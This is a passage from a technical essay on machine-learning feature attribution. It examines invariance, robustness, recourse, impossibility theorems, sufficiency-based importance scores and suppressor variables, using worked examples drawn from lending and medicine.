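where $\tilde x$ and $\tilde x'$ are the input and the baseline in the new units. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with temperature.

Suppose a hospital's risk score rises by 10 points for each degree Celsius above 37, and a patient has a temperature of 39 °C. In Fahrenheit, her temperature is 102.2, the reference point is 98.6, and each degree adds 5.56 points.

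| Method | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 5.56 |
| Gradient times input | 390 | 568 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value, baseline 37 °C (98.6 °F) | 20 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value, baseline 0 in either unit | 390 | 568 |

The last row is consistent with the property, because 0 °F is colder than 0 °C and the two attributions therefore use different baseline temperatures. But an analyst who accepts a default baseline of zero can easily lose the benefit of the property.

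In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) test attribution methods by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network to cancel it, so the outputs stay the same. They argue that a reliable method should then give the same attributions. For example, a network might output the brightness of one pixel, say 0.8. If we add 1 to the data, the pixel becomes 1.8 and the new network subtracts 1. The attribution from gradient times input changes from 0.8 to 1.8, and so does the one from Integrated Gradients if the baseline stays at zero.

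For Integrated Gradients to give the same attribution, the baseline must be converted along with the data. Black was 0 and is now 1, and with a baseline of 1 Integrated Gradients gives 0.8 again. A baseline of 0 now describes a pixel darker than black, for which the new network outputs −1. The definition of affine scale invariance already converts the input and the baseline together. Gradient times input still fails, because it has no baseline to adjust. The test also reveals a common mistake with tabular data, which is to keep a baseline of zero after standardising. Analysts often standardise by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then stands for the average applicant instead of one with no income or savings, so software that uses zero by default changes the comparison without warning.

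The property covers only changes of unit and zero point. Suppose a model multiplies two features. The first rises from 1 at the baseline to 4, and the second from 1 to 2. Integrated Gradients attributes 4.5 to the first and 2.5 to the second. If the analyst expresses the first feature on a logarithmic scale, as people often do with incomes, the attributions become 4.84 and 2.16, because the method's straight path on the logarithmic scale is a curve on the original one. The Shapley values stay at 4.5 and 2.5, since they use only the features' values at the two end points.

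### Similar cases, similar explanations

An attribution method is continuous if the attributions for a nearby input approach those for $x$ as that input approaches $x$. A stricter version sets a limit $L$ on how fast they can change:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|.$$

Researchers use "robustness" for both. Taimeskhanov and Garreau distinguish robustness from stability under small changes to the model, the condition they used in their bound for nearly linear models.

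People who compare cases have the best reason to want robustness. Two colleagues with almost the same finances will wonder why one's decision is attributed to her income and the other's to her savings. A doctor who compares a patient with similar earlier patients needs to know that a different explanation reflects a real difference. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) give a similar reason in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, which is that people in similar positions should get similar options for changing a decision.

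Shapley values with a fixed baseline are as robust as the model. Each attribution is an average of differences between model outputs, so if a small change in the input changes each of these outputs by at most $\varepsilon$, each attribution changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. Conditional Shapley values have no such guarantee. When the value function averages over people with exactly matching values, a little noise can remove all the matches, as it did in the diabetes data.

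Integrated Gradients attributions can jump even when the model's output doesn't. In the loan limit example, the method credits everything to the smaller of income and collateral. If an applicant's income of \$100,000 and collateral of \$101,000 are swapped, all the credit moves from income to collateral, although the limit stays the same. The Shapley value splits the limit equally in both cases. Fokkema and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as always continuous, but this requires the model's gradient to be continuous, and here it jumps when income equals collateral.

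### Why recourse can rule out robustness

Fokkema and colleagues prove that some models allow no attribution method to be robust and also show every person how to get a better decision. They read an attribution as a direction in which to change the features, and not as a division of credit. A person with features $x$ can move to any permitted point $y$ within a distance $\delta$. She is satisfied if her utility $u_f(x, y)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, which could mean getting a loan or raising her credit score by 50 points. Let $T(x)$ be the set of points that she can reach and that would satisfy her. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

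$$\phi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

This requirement is weak, since the attribution can have any length and point to any satisfactory option, and if there are no options it can be anything.

The theorem assumes that utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, that some change in output would satisfy a person who is not already satisfied, and that the permitted inputs include a line segment longer than $\delta$. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no method is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

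One of their examples shows why. A website accepts only profile pictures with enough contrast between the person and the background. Let $d$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, and suppose the website accepts a picture if $d$ is at least 1 or at most −1. A user can change $d$ by up to 1.5.

At $d = 0.6$, she can reach 1 but not −1, so the attribution must be positive, meaning that she should lighten the background. At $d = -0.6$, she can reach only −1, so it must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between. But every user in between can get her picture accepted, and she can't learn how from an attribution of zero. The attribution can avoid zero only by jumping from negative to positive, and then users with nearly identical pictures get opposite advice.

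Each method must fail in one of these two ways. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. For the squared contrast $d^2$ it gives $2d$, which is continuous but zero at $d = 0$, so it offers no recourse there. A method that points to the nearest acceptable picture always offers recourse, but its attribution jumps from −1 to 1 at $d = 0$. In an experiment with a rejected picture that had almost no contrast, SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced uniform maps, and none showed the user that she could darken the background.

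Although the problem arises at a single value of $d$, Fokkema and colleagues point out that everybody close to a jump can find a similar person who gets very different advice. They expect the conflict in most models that people use, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with one squared feature.

### When both are possible

The conflict in the picture example is unavoidable only if users can change $d$ by at least 1 but less than 2. If they can change it by less than 1, users near zero have no options, so no user there loses useful advice when the attribution passes through zero. If they can change it by 2 or more, every user can reach $d = 1$, so the method can give all of them the same advice.

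Fokkema and colleagues identify more general cases in which a method can have both properties:

- The person wants a particular class, there are no constraints on her changes, and the accepted region is convex, which means that a straight line between two accepted points never leaves it. The nearest accepted point is then unique and moves gradually with $x$, so an attribution that points to it works. This covers linear models. It would also cover a check that accepted only pictures with $d$ between −1 and 1.
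- The goal depends on the starting point, such as doubling one's score, but the set of satisfactory points is closed and changes gradually with $x$, and the nearest of them is always unique.
- The person can change only one feature. Here they give an exact condition. It must be possible to assign a feature and a direction to everyone who needs a change and can make one, so that groups with different advice never touch. Between them there must be people who need no change or have no options.

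They also suggest changing what the explanation reports. A list of all the options can vary gradually even when a single recommendation cannot, and the user in the picture example would learn that she can either lighten or darken the background. The explanation could also use a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected picture, though the user has to work out how. If neither is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, because an explanation meant to provide recourse has to do so.

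### Smooth explanations of abrupt models

Robustness can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a credit score of at least 600. The decision changes from 0 to 1 between scores of 599 and 600, so the sum of an efficient method's attributions must also jump by 1 there. Without this jump, the attributions wouldn't show an applicant with a score of 599 that she was one point short.

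In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version. They call a method locally faithful if the difference between two nearby attributions is at least some fixed multiple of the difference between the model's outputs. Where the output jumps, a locally faithful method can't be stable. Efficient methods with a fixed baseline always meet this condition. The result doesn't apply to SmoothGrad, because averaging over noisy copies of the input amounts to explaining a blurred model instead of the one that decides the application. In the blurred model, approval becomes gradually more likely as the score approaches 600.

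A reader who compares similar cases should therefore object only to jumps in attribution that the outputs don't justify. The jump at a credit score of 600 is justified. The jump in the loan limit example is harder to defend because the limit itself barely changes, although the jump does show the applicant which of the two amounts is limiting her loan.

### Axioms for noisy and redundant inputs

Sengupta and colleagues propose four reliability axioms. Attributions should change little if the input contains slight noise, two features become redundant, the developer updates the model slightly, or the data distribution shifts slightly.

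The failure that they prove for Shapley explanations concerns redundancy. They build one feature from another plus independent noise $Z$,

$$x_j = \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z + \alpha x_i,$$

and let $\alpha$ approach 1, so that the noise vanishes and $x_j$ becomes a copy of $x_i$. For the model $f = x_i x_j$, they show that the DeepSHAP attributions of the two features need not become equal. If both features have the value $a$ in the limit, the attributions differ by

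$$\phi_i - \phi_j = a\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big),$$

where the means come from the background data that stand in for absent features. For example, if both features equal 2 and the background is a single case with $x_i = 1$ and $x_j = 0$, the attributions are 1 and 3.

This proof works only if the features are not copies of each other in the background data. If they are copies there too, the two means are equal and the difference disappears. The unequal attributions in the numerical example are also reasonable, because $x_j$ is further from its background value than $x_i$.

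The redundancy axiom discards the redundant feature's attribution and compares the remaining attributions with those obtained after merging it with the feature it duplicates. With two identical income columns, the conditional value function gives each column 5.83 points, while a single income column gets 12.5, so the method violates the axiom even though it treats the copies equally. Any efficient method that shares credit between copies has the same problem. Adding the copies' attributions before the comparison would be fairer.

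The guarantees for the other axioms mostly restate their assumptions:

| Small change | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|
| Noise in the input | Near the input, the attributions change at most in proportion to it. |
| Update of the model | The attributions change at most in proportion to the model's parameters. |
| Shift in the data | The attributions change at most in proportion to the input everywhere, and the old and new distributions are close in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the data to turn one into the other. |

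A separate theorem on noise assumes that the model is smooth and that attributions are a smooth function of the model's output alone. Ordinary attribution methods don't meet the second assumption, because two applicants can both score 40 for different reasons. Sengupta and colleagues' positive results about redundancy assume that the method is continuous and already handles merged features consistently, which is close to what the axiom requires. Their condition on parameters is also hard to reconcile with implementation invariance, since two networks with very different parameters can compute the same function.

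Sengupta and colleagues measure reliability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the attributions. There is reason to be cautious about their results. On recordings of brain activity, random attributions changed less from one time step to the next (0.004) than those of SHAP (0.012) or Integrated Gradients (0.024), and one reported change for SHAP is negative, although a distance cannot be negative. A method that gives the same attributions for every input gets a perfect score. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. But their own theorem about models whose output jumps implies that reliability is not always necessary, because a faithful explanation of a cut-off has to be unstable at the cut-off.

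## What an attribution allows a user to infer about the model

Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 15 points. Under the usual loan model, $f = 10I + 10S + 20IS$, an applicant then needs both income and savings, while under the simpler model, $g = 20I + 20S$, either one is enough. Our applicant has income and savings, so both models approve her, and we have already seen that they give her the same attributions. Explaining the decision instead of the score doesn't distinguish the models either, because income and savings then get 1/2 each under both.

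If she is about to spend her savings on a car, she will want to know whether she would still qualify. She would under $g$ but not under $f$, and her attributions are the same in both cases.

### Attributions as evidence in a test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of ambiguity is widespread. The paper studies questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether the score would rise if the applicant saved a little more.

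They treat the user as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with savings near the applicant's present amount, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attributions $\phi(f)$ and follows some rule $h$, which gives the probability that she rejects the null hypothesis. If $F_0$ contains the models that fit the null hypothesis and $F_1$ those that fit the alternative, the quality of her rule depends on two numbers:

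$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0}\big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and sensitivity (unrelated to the axioms of that name) is the probability that she correctly rejects it. Both are worst-case probabilities over all the models in question. If she ignores the attributions and guesses at random, the two always sum to 1. For example, rejecting with probability 0.3 gives a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

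The theorem covers methods that satisfy efficiency and a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. The condition says that if a model is a sum of terms with one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP with an interventional value function and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements. For every such method, and for any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart,

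$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

No rule based on the attributions is therefore guaranteed to do better than guessing.

### Why the proof works

In this example, three models use only savings, measured in thousands of dollars. The applicant has 5, the baseline is 0, and each model's score is linear between the amounts in the table.

| Model | Score at 0 | at 4 | at 5 | at 6 | Attribution of savings |
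|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | +20 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | +20 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 50 | 60 | −30 |

The attribution is the score at 5 minus the score at 0. It is +20 under both Model A and Model B, but saving another thousand dollars would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Suppose that when she sees +20, she rejects the claim "the score rises" with probability $p$. She is then right with probability $1 - p$ under A and $p$ under B, so the two probabilities sum to 1. Models A and C behave identically between 4 and 6, but their attributions have opposite signs.

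The general proof does the same for any local behaviour and any desired attribution. When the model is a sum of one-feature terms, the two requirements fix feature $j$'s attribution at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, where the expectation is over the baseline distribution. The proof keeps $f_j$ unchanged near the applicant and adds a sloping line further away. The slope can be chosen to give the average, and therefore the attribution, any value.

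This requires two assumptions. First, the baseline distribution must put some probability outside the range the user is asking about, and a single training example there is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that have the behaviour in question within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks can represent such functions.

The gradient does not have this problem, since it depends only on the model near the input. At savings of 5, it is +10 under A, −10 under B and +10 under C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient is always right about whether a sufficiently small change affects the output noticeably. However, the applicant can't learn from the gradient whether the score stops rising at 6.

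### A theorem that others misreport

The theorem concerns what users can learn from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix that SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. Some authors incorrectly describe the result as a contradiction between desirable properties. Sarpong and Commey write that it shows no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

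When two features are strongly correlated, retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance. Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking then can't simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same across retrained models and order every feature without ties. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. So a ranking can be right about one model and still be a poor guide to the next version. They propose averaging attributions over many trained models and reporting ties.

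### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more on average. This is the question about savings in the table, and the attribution may be useless for answering it. This failure can affect any applicant, unlike the conflict between recourse and robustness, which affected people near a point where the best advice changes.

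The other use is finding spurious features, which the model should ignore. For example, a network that detects disease in X-rays may rely on a hospital's watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether small changes to the feature leave the output exactly the same or can change it by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. Again, no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to answer this better than guessing. They cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and others as misreading near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured benefit.

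The theorem doesn't apply if the user's question is about the baseline itself. Under Models A and B, the applicant can correctly infer from the +20 that she would lose 20 points if she had no savings. Similarly, an auditor could use a copy of the X-ray without the watermark as the baseline. The attributions of the watermark's pixels then sum to the exact change in output from removing it. The auditor would learn nothing about the effect of a fainter watermark, but she may not need to know that.

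### How often the inference fails

A worst case over all models may be rare in practice. To show that failures can be common, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ follows a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x = 1$ the attribution and the slope have different signs for at least a quarter of these models if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. The proof also assumes that the baseline mean of $x$ is zero, a condition missing from the statement. The failure rate depends heavily on the baseline. When $n = 2$ and the baseline average of $x^2$ is 0.6, the signs differ for 30% of models if the mean of $x$ is 0, but for only 8% if it is 0.7.

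They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in bacteria, and the age of shellfish) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and small photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, using 20 altered copies of each example. For recourse, the rule was to raise a feature if its attribution exceeded a threshold. For spurious features, it was to flag a feature if the size of its attribution exceeded a threshold. The correct answer for spurious features depended on whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparison cases. They tried 40 thresholds for each rule.

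SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

The recourse results partly reflect the rule used to turn attributions into advice. Suppose a linear model raises a score by 10 points for every thousand dollars saved, and the baseline is mean savings of $5,000. An applicant with $3,000 has an attribution of −20, so under the rule she should save less, although saving more would raise her score. Dividing −20 by her distance from the mean, −2 thousand dollars, gives the correct effect of 10 points per thousand dollars. If the baseline is the lowest savings in the data, this distance is never negative and the rule works. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline of minimum values than with one of mean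 values. The rule is still a fair test of practice, since Bilodeau and colleagues took it from published applications.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, used another test of whether attribution methods detect spurious features. They randomly gave each bird photograph one of two labels, then altered the photographs with one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Only the alteration could predict the label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using it. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all of their attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image.

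This is better than chance, but not good enough to identify an unknown artefact with confidence. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a network can base a prediction on either. The paper advises developers to first do a "dry run" by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the planned method finds it.

### Asking the model directly

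Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model often enough to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance $\delta$, one can try $n$ random values in that range and see whether the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm. Suppose that a change of one unit in the feature can change the output by at most $L$. If the output changes by $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, it must also change at all nearby values, so the search has a good chance of finding one of them. They give the probability of success as

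$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For a watermark of ten pixels, with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough for a 90% chance. This is too low for the worst case, because the formula assumes that the largest change occurs well inside the range. If it occurs at the edge, half of the nearby values lie outside the range, and $2\varepsilon$ must be replaced by $\varepsilon$. When this happens for all ten pixels, the number of evaluations rises to about 22 million.

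A question about one feature is far easier to answer. With the same numbers, evaluating the model at five evenly spaced values of that feature always reveals the change. The applicant who wants to buy a car needs to evaluate the model only once, with income and no savings. Her score is then 10 under $f$ and 20 under $g$, so she learns whether she would still qualify.

Changing one feature at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out when either of two features is enough. The applicant can avoid this weakness by looking at the scores for all four combinations of income and savings. The Shapley calculation uses the same four scores but reduces them to two numbers.

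### When attributions do support an inference

The theorem shows that a user can't rule out failure if she knows only that the model belongs to a rich class. If she also knows that the model is linear, she can recover each coefficient, as in the savings example. If she knows that the score either never falls or never rises with savings, one attribution can show her which is true. For example, if she has more savings than a single baseline applicant, and the Shapley value or Integrated Gradients gives her savings a positive attribution, then the score must never fall as savings increase. The attribution still doesn't show whether a small increase would help, because the score may be flat near her present savings.

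The result also concerns the explanation of a single input. A user who has explanations for several nearby inputs can add up the attributions for each, and by efficiency these sums differ by the same amounts as the outputs. The user could find the same differences by comparing the outputs directly.

Conditional Shapley values are outside the theorem as well. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them but have not proved it.

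### Features that fix the prediction

Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors criticise Shapley values from the standpoint of logic in papers including *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They start by defining a sufficient set of features. A set is sufficient for a prediction if, when its features keep their values, the model gives the same prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

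*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a lender that approves three kinds of applicant: those over 20 who want to pay for education, those with a credit score above 700, and those with more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who qualifies in all three ways, the minimal sufficient sets are age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone, so all four features are relevant.

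Relevance can also be defined using contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different prediction, and a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one such set.

Shapley values can contradict feature relevance. Suppose a lender assigns interest bands, with higher numbers for more expensive loans. Income and savings are independent, and each is present half the time.

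| | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| **No income** | band 4 | band 0 |
| **Income** | band 1 | band 1 |

An applicant with both is in band 1, and her income alone fixes this, so income is relevant and savings are irrelevant. The mean band is 1.5 over all applicants, 1 over those who share her income, and 0.5 over those who share her savings. Income contributes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when it comes first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0 even though income fixes her band. Savings contribute 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 when they come first and 1 − 1 = 0 when they come second, so the Shapley value of this irrelevant feature is −0.5, the whole difference between her band and the mean.

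A different value function does not necessarily help. If the baseline is a single applicant with neither income nor savings, income gets −1 and savings get −2, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first.

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) classifies such conflicts, including the one in this example, where an irrelevant feature has a non-zero value and a relevant feature has a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations and will lead people to overlook important features. It suggests that one cause is that Shapley values use sets of features that should not count. In the interest example, the credit for savings comes entirely from the case where income is unknown.

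### Scores built on sufficient sets

A list of all minimal sufficient sets can be too long to read, so Biradar and colleagues condense it into one score per feature. They propose three scores, each of which is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms:

- The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature.
- The Deegan–Packel index also counts them, but a set with $k$ features counts only $1/k$.
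- The responsibility index is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest such set.

For the applicant who qualifies in three ways, the Holler–Packel index is 1 for every feature. The other two indices are 1/2 for age and purpose and 1 for credit score and bank balance. All three indices are zero for irrelevant features.

We can also use the Deegan–Packel and responsibility indices to answer the question we began with. If the applicant needs both income and savings, the only minimal sufficient set contains both, and each feature gets 1/2. If either is enough, each is a minimal sufficient set by itself and gets 1.

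Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object that scores of this kind ignore sets that are nearly sufficient. Fixing one set of features may rule out most of the ways to change a prediction while fixing another rules out few, but neither gets any credit if it falls short of ruling out all of them. Their replacement, AxFi, starts from the contrastive explanations. Each one, $Y$, has a weight $w_Y$, the number of altered inputs that change the prediction by changing exactly the features in $Y$. With $n$ contrastive explanations, the value function is

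$$v(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{Y:\, Y \cap T \neq \emptyset} w_Y,$$

because fixing any feature in $Y$ rules out all the altered inputs that belong to $Y$. AxFi then applies the Shapley or Banzhaf rule to this value function. In the Shapley version, each $w_Y$ is shared equally among the features in $Y$.

Their example is a classifier with three features and an input whose class stays the same as long as any two features keep their values. The three pairs of features are both the minimal sufficient sets and the contrastive explanations, so Biradar and colleagues' indices give all three features the same importance. But only one way of changing features 1 and 2 together alters the class, compared with four ways for features 1 and 3 and two for features 2 and 3.

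| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deegan–Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AxFi, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

AxFi separates the features, and so does the ordinary Shapley value if all inputs are equally likely. Both put them in the same order, but only AxFi guarantees that irrelevant features get zero. In the interest example, it gives all the credit to income.

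Under its published definition, AxFi gives income and savings the same scores whether a lender requires both or accepts either. If the lender requires both, each feature forms its own contrastive explanation with a weight of 1, so AxFi gives each feature 1/2. If either is enough, the only contrastive explanation contains both features, and each again gets 1/2.

Computation is another obstacle. Biradar and colleagues note that finding minimal sufficient sets is intractable for most common types of model. Huang and colleagues can compute AxFi efficiently for decision trees, but other models may have exponentially many contrastive explanations.

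### Sufficiency and average contribution

A defender of Shapley values can reply that sufficiency and average contribution are different questions. Suppose half of all applicants have income and, independently, half have savings, and a lender approves anyone with either. An applicant has income but no savings. Her income guarantees approval, so her lack of savings is irrelevant, but its interventional Shapley value is −1/8. This value is reasonable because lacking savings counts against people on average. The lender approves three quarters of all applicants but only half of those without savings.

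The conflict also does not refute any Shapley axiom. Biradar and colleagues define a null feature as one that belongs to no minimal sufficient set, and SHAP fails the "Null Feature" property they base on that definition. In both examples, savings is not a null player in the usual Shapley sense.

Relevance can also mislead someone who wants to know what usually matters. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a good income unless they give one particular combination of answers to 20 yes/no questions. If the answers are independent and evenly split, about one person in a million gives that combination. For an applicant with a good income whose answers all differ from that combination, income together with any one answer is a minimal sufficient set, so all 20 answers are relevant. The responsibility index gives 1/2 to income and to each answer. The Shapley value gives each answer less than a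 millionth, which better reflects how little the questions affect most decisions.

The definition of sufficiency also covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. If a model would treat a pregnant man differently, sex may become relevant to a prediction even though the difference could not arise for any real person. The interventional value function has the same weakness, but it averages over impossible inputs, whereas a single such input is enough to make a set of features insufficient.

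The reply does not help a reader who takes a Shapley value of zero to mean that a feature has no bearing on her case. In the interest example, she would conclude that her income doesn't matter, although losing it would move her to another band. One solution is to report both kinds of information. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment*, a study of models that diagnose dementia, ranks the features by importance and also calculates how necessary and how sufficient each one is for a diagnosis.

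## Association with the outcome: feature selection and scientific discovery

A biologist who trains a model to predict a disease is usually more interested in the disease than in the model. If a gene gets a large attribution, she will want to conclude that the gene is associated with the disease. None of the properties discussed so far justifies this conclusion, because they concern the model's output and not the outcome it was trained to predict.

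Wilming, Haufe and co-authors proposed the statistical association property to fill this gap. As Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) define it in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a method has the property if a non-zero attribution always means that the feature is statistically associated with the outcome $Y$:

$$\phi_j \neq 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are not independent.}$$

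In practice, "non-zero" means significantly different from zero. The property holds in one direction only, so a feature associated with the outcome may still get an attribution of zero.

### Features that only remove noise

Suppose the outcome $Y$ and a feature $X_2$ are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Let a second feature be $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The model $f = X_1 + X_2$ then always predicts the outcome correctly. No model could do this with $X_1$ alone, because $X_1$ is 0 half the time, and the outcome is then equally likely to be 1 or −1. $X_2$ is a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from $X_1$.

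This example comes from Haufe and colleagues, apart from the numbers. The next table lists the Shapley values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in each of the four possible cases.

| $Y$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

In the first row, the interventional value function gives all the credit to the feature that is unrelated to the outcome. This attribution describes the model correctly, since editing only the $X_2$ field would change the output. But if something in the world changed $X_2$, $X_1$ would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

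They also describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose a person's blood pressure is 100 plus half her age, plus 20 if she has the disease. The model (blood pressure − 100 − age/2)/20 is then 1 for every sick person and 0 for every healthy one. If the average age is 50 and half the people are sick, the average blood pressure is 135. A sick 80-year-old has a blood pressure of 160, and her interventional attributions are 1.25 for blood pressure and −0.75 for age. The disease is equally common at every age, but her doctor might conclude from the negative attribution that old age protects against it. The attribution is negative only because the model subtracts the rise in blood pressure that comes with age.

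Real data are noisier, but the effect remains. If $X_2$ is correlated with the noise in $X_1$, the best linear model gives $X_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of $X_1$, where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features. With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1 = 2s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's. However, this comparison depends on the features' units. If both features are standardized, the suppressor's weight is always smaller in magnitude in this example.

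Haufe and colleagues list the methods that attribute importance to suppressors: Shapley values, both versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, counterfactual explanations, permutation importance and partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction as one feature varies). Common tests of attribution methods don't reveal the problem. If a test alters the features with the highest attributions and checks whether accuracy falls, a suppressor's high attribution will appear correct, because the model predicts worse without that feature. Choosing a simple model doesn't help either, since linear regression also gives suppressors nonzero coefficients.

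Pattern is one method that gives the suppressor $X_2$ zero attribution in this example. It relates each feature separately to the output of a linear model, and the covariance between $X_2$ and the output is zero. Researchers have since extended the idea to non-linear models.

### Is the property necessary?

Haufe and colleagues claim that the statistical association property is necessary for three common uses of attributions: checking models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing interventions. The claim is too strong for all three uses.

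Haufe and colleagues worry that experts checking a model will draw the wrong conclusion from a suppressor. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may reject a good model when she sees the −0.75 for age. Experts may likewise reject a hiring model that uses an applicant's sex only to remove a bias from a test score. These risks are real, but hiding the suppressor creates another. Suppose the hospital starts giving its elderly patients a drug that removes the age-related rise in blood pressure. A sick 80-year-old now has a blood pressure of 120, and the model gives her a score of (120 − 100 − 40)/20 = −1, which is lower than a healthy person's score. An engineer can foresee this failure only if she knows that the model corrects for age. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want to see every feature a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve developers,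 doctors and regulators. Someone checking a model needs to see the suppressor and be told what it does.

For scientific discovery, the property is needed if the biologist wants to read each attribution as evidence of an association. But she could test each gene against the disease directly, without training a model. Haufe and colleagues mention the more ambitious hope that models will reveal complex interactions among genes. Suppose a disease occurs exactly when a person has one of two gene variants but not both, and each variant is independently present in half the population. Half of the people with the first variant are sick, and so are half of those without it. The same is true of the second variant. The property therefore requires attributions of zero for both genes, although together they determine the disease. No efficient method can meet this requirement for a perfect model, because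 the attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is never zero here.

For interventions, an association is not sufficient, as Haufe and colleagues accept. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, imagine that smokers often chew gum and that doctors recommend gum for earache. Chewing gum is then associated with cancer because of smoking, but giving up gum would prevent nothing. (Earache is a suppressor here, since somebody who chews gum without having an earache is more likely to smoke.)

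A feature can also affect the outcome without being associated with it. Suppose a drug halves mortality, from 50% to 25% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. If three quarters of treated patients and one quarter of untreated patients are severe cases, 20% of each group die. The drug is not associated with death in these data, so a method with the property would give it zero, even though it saves lives.

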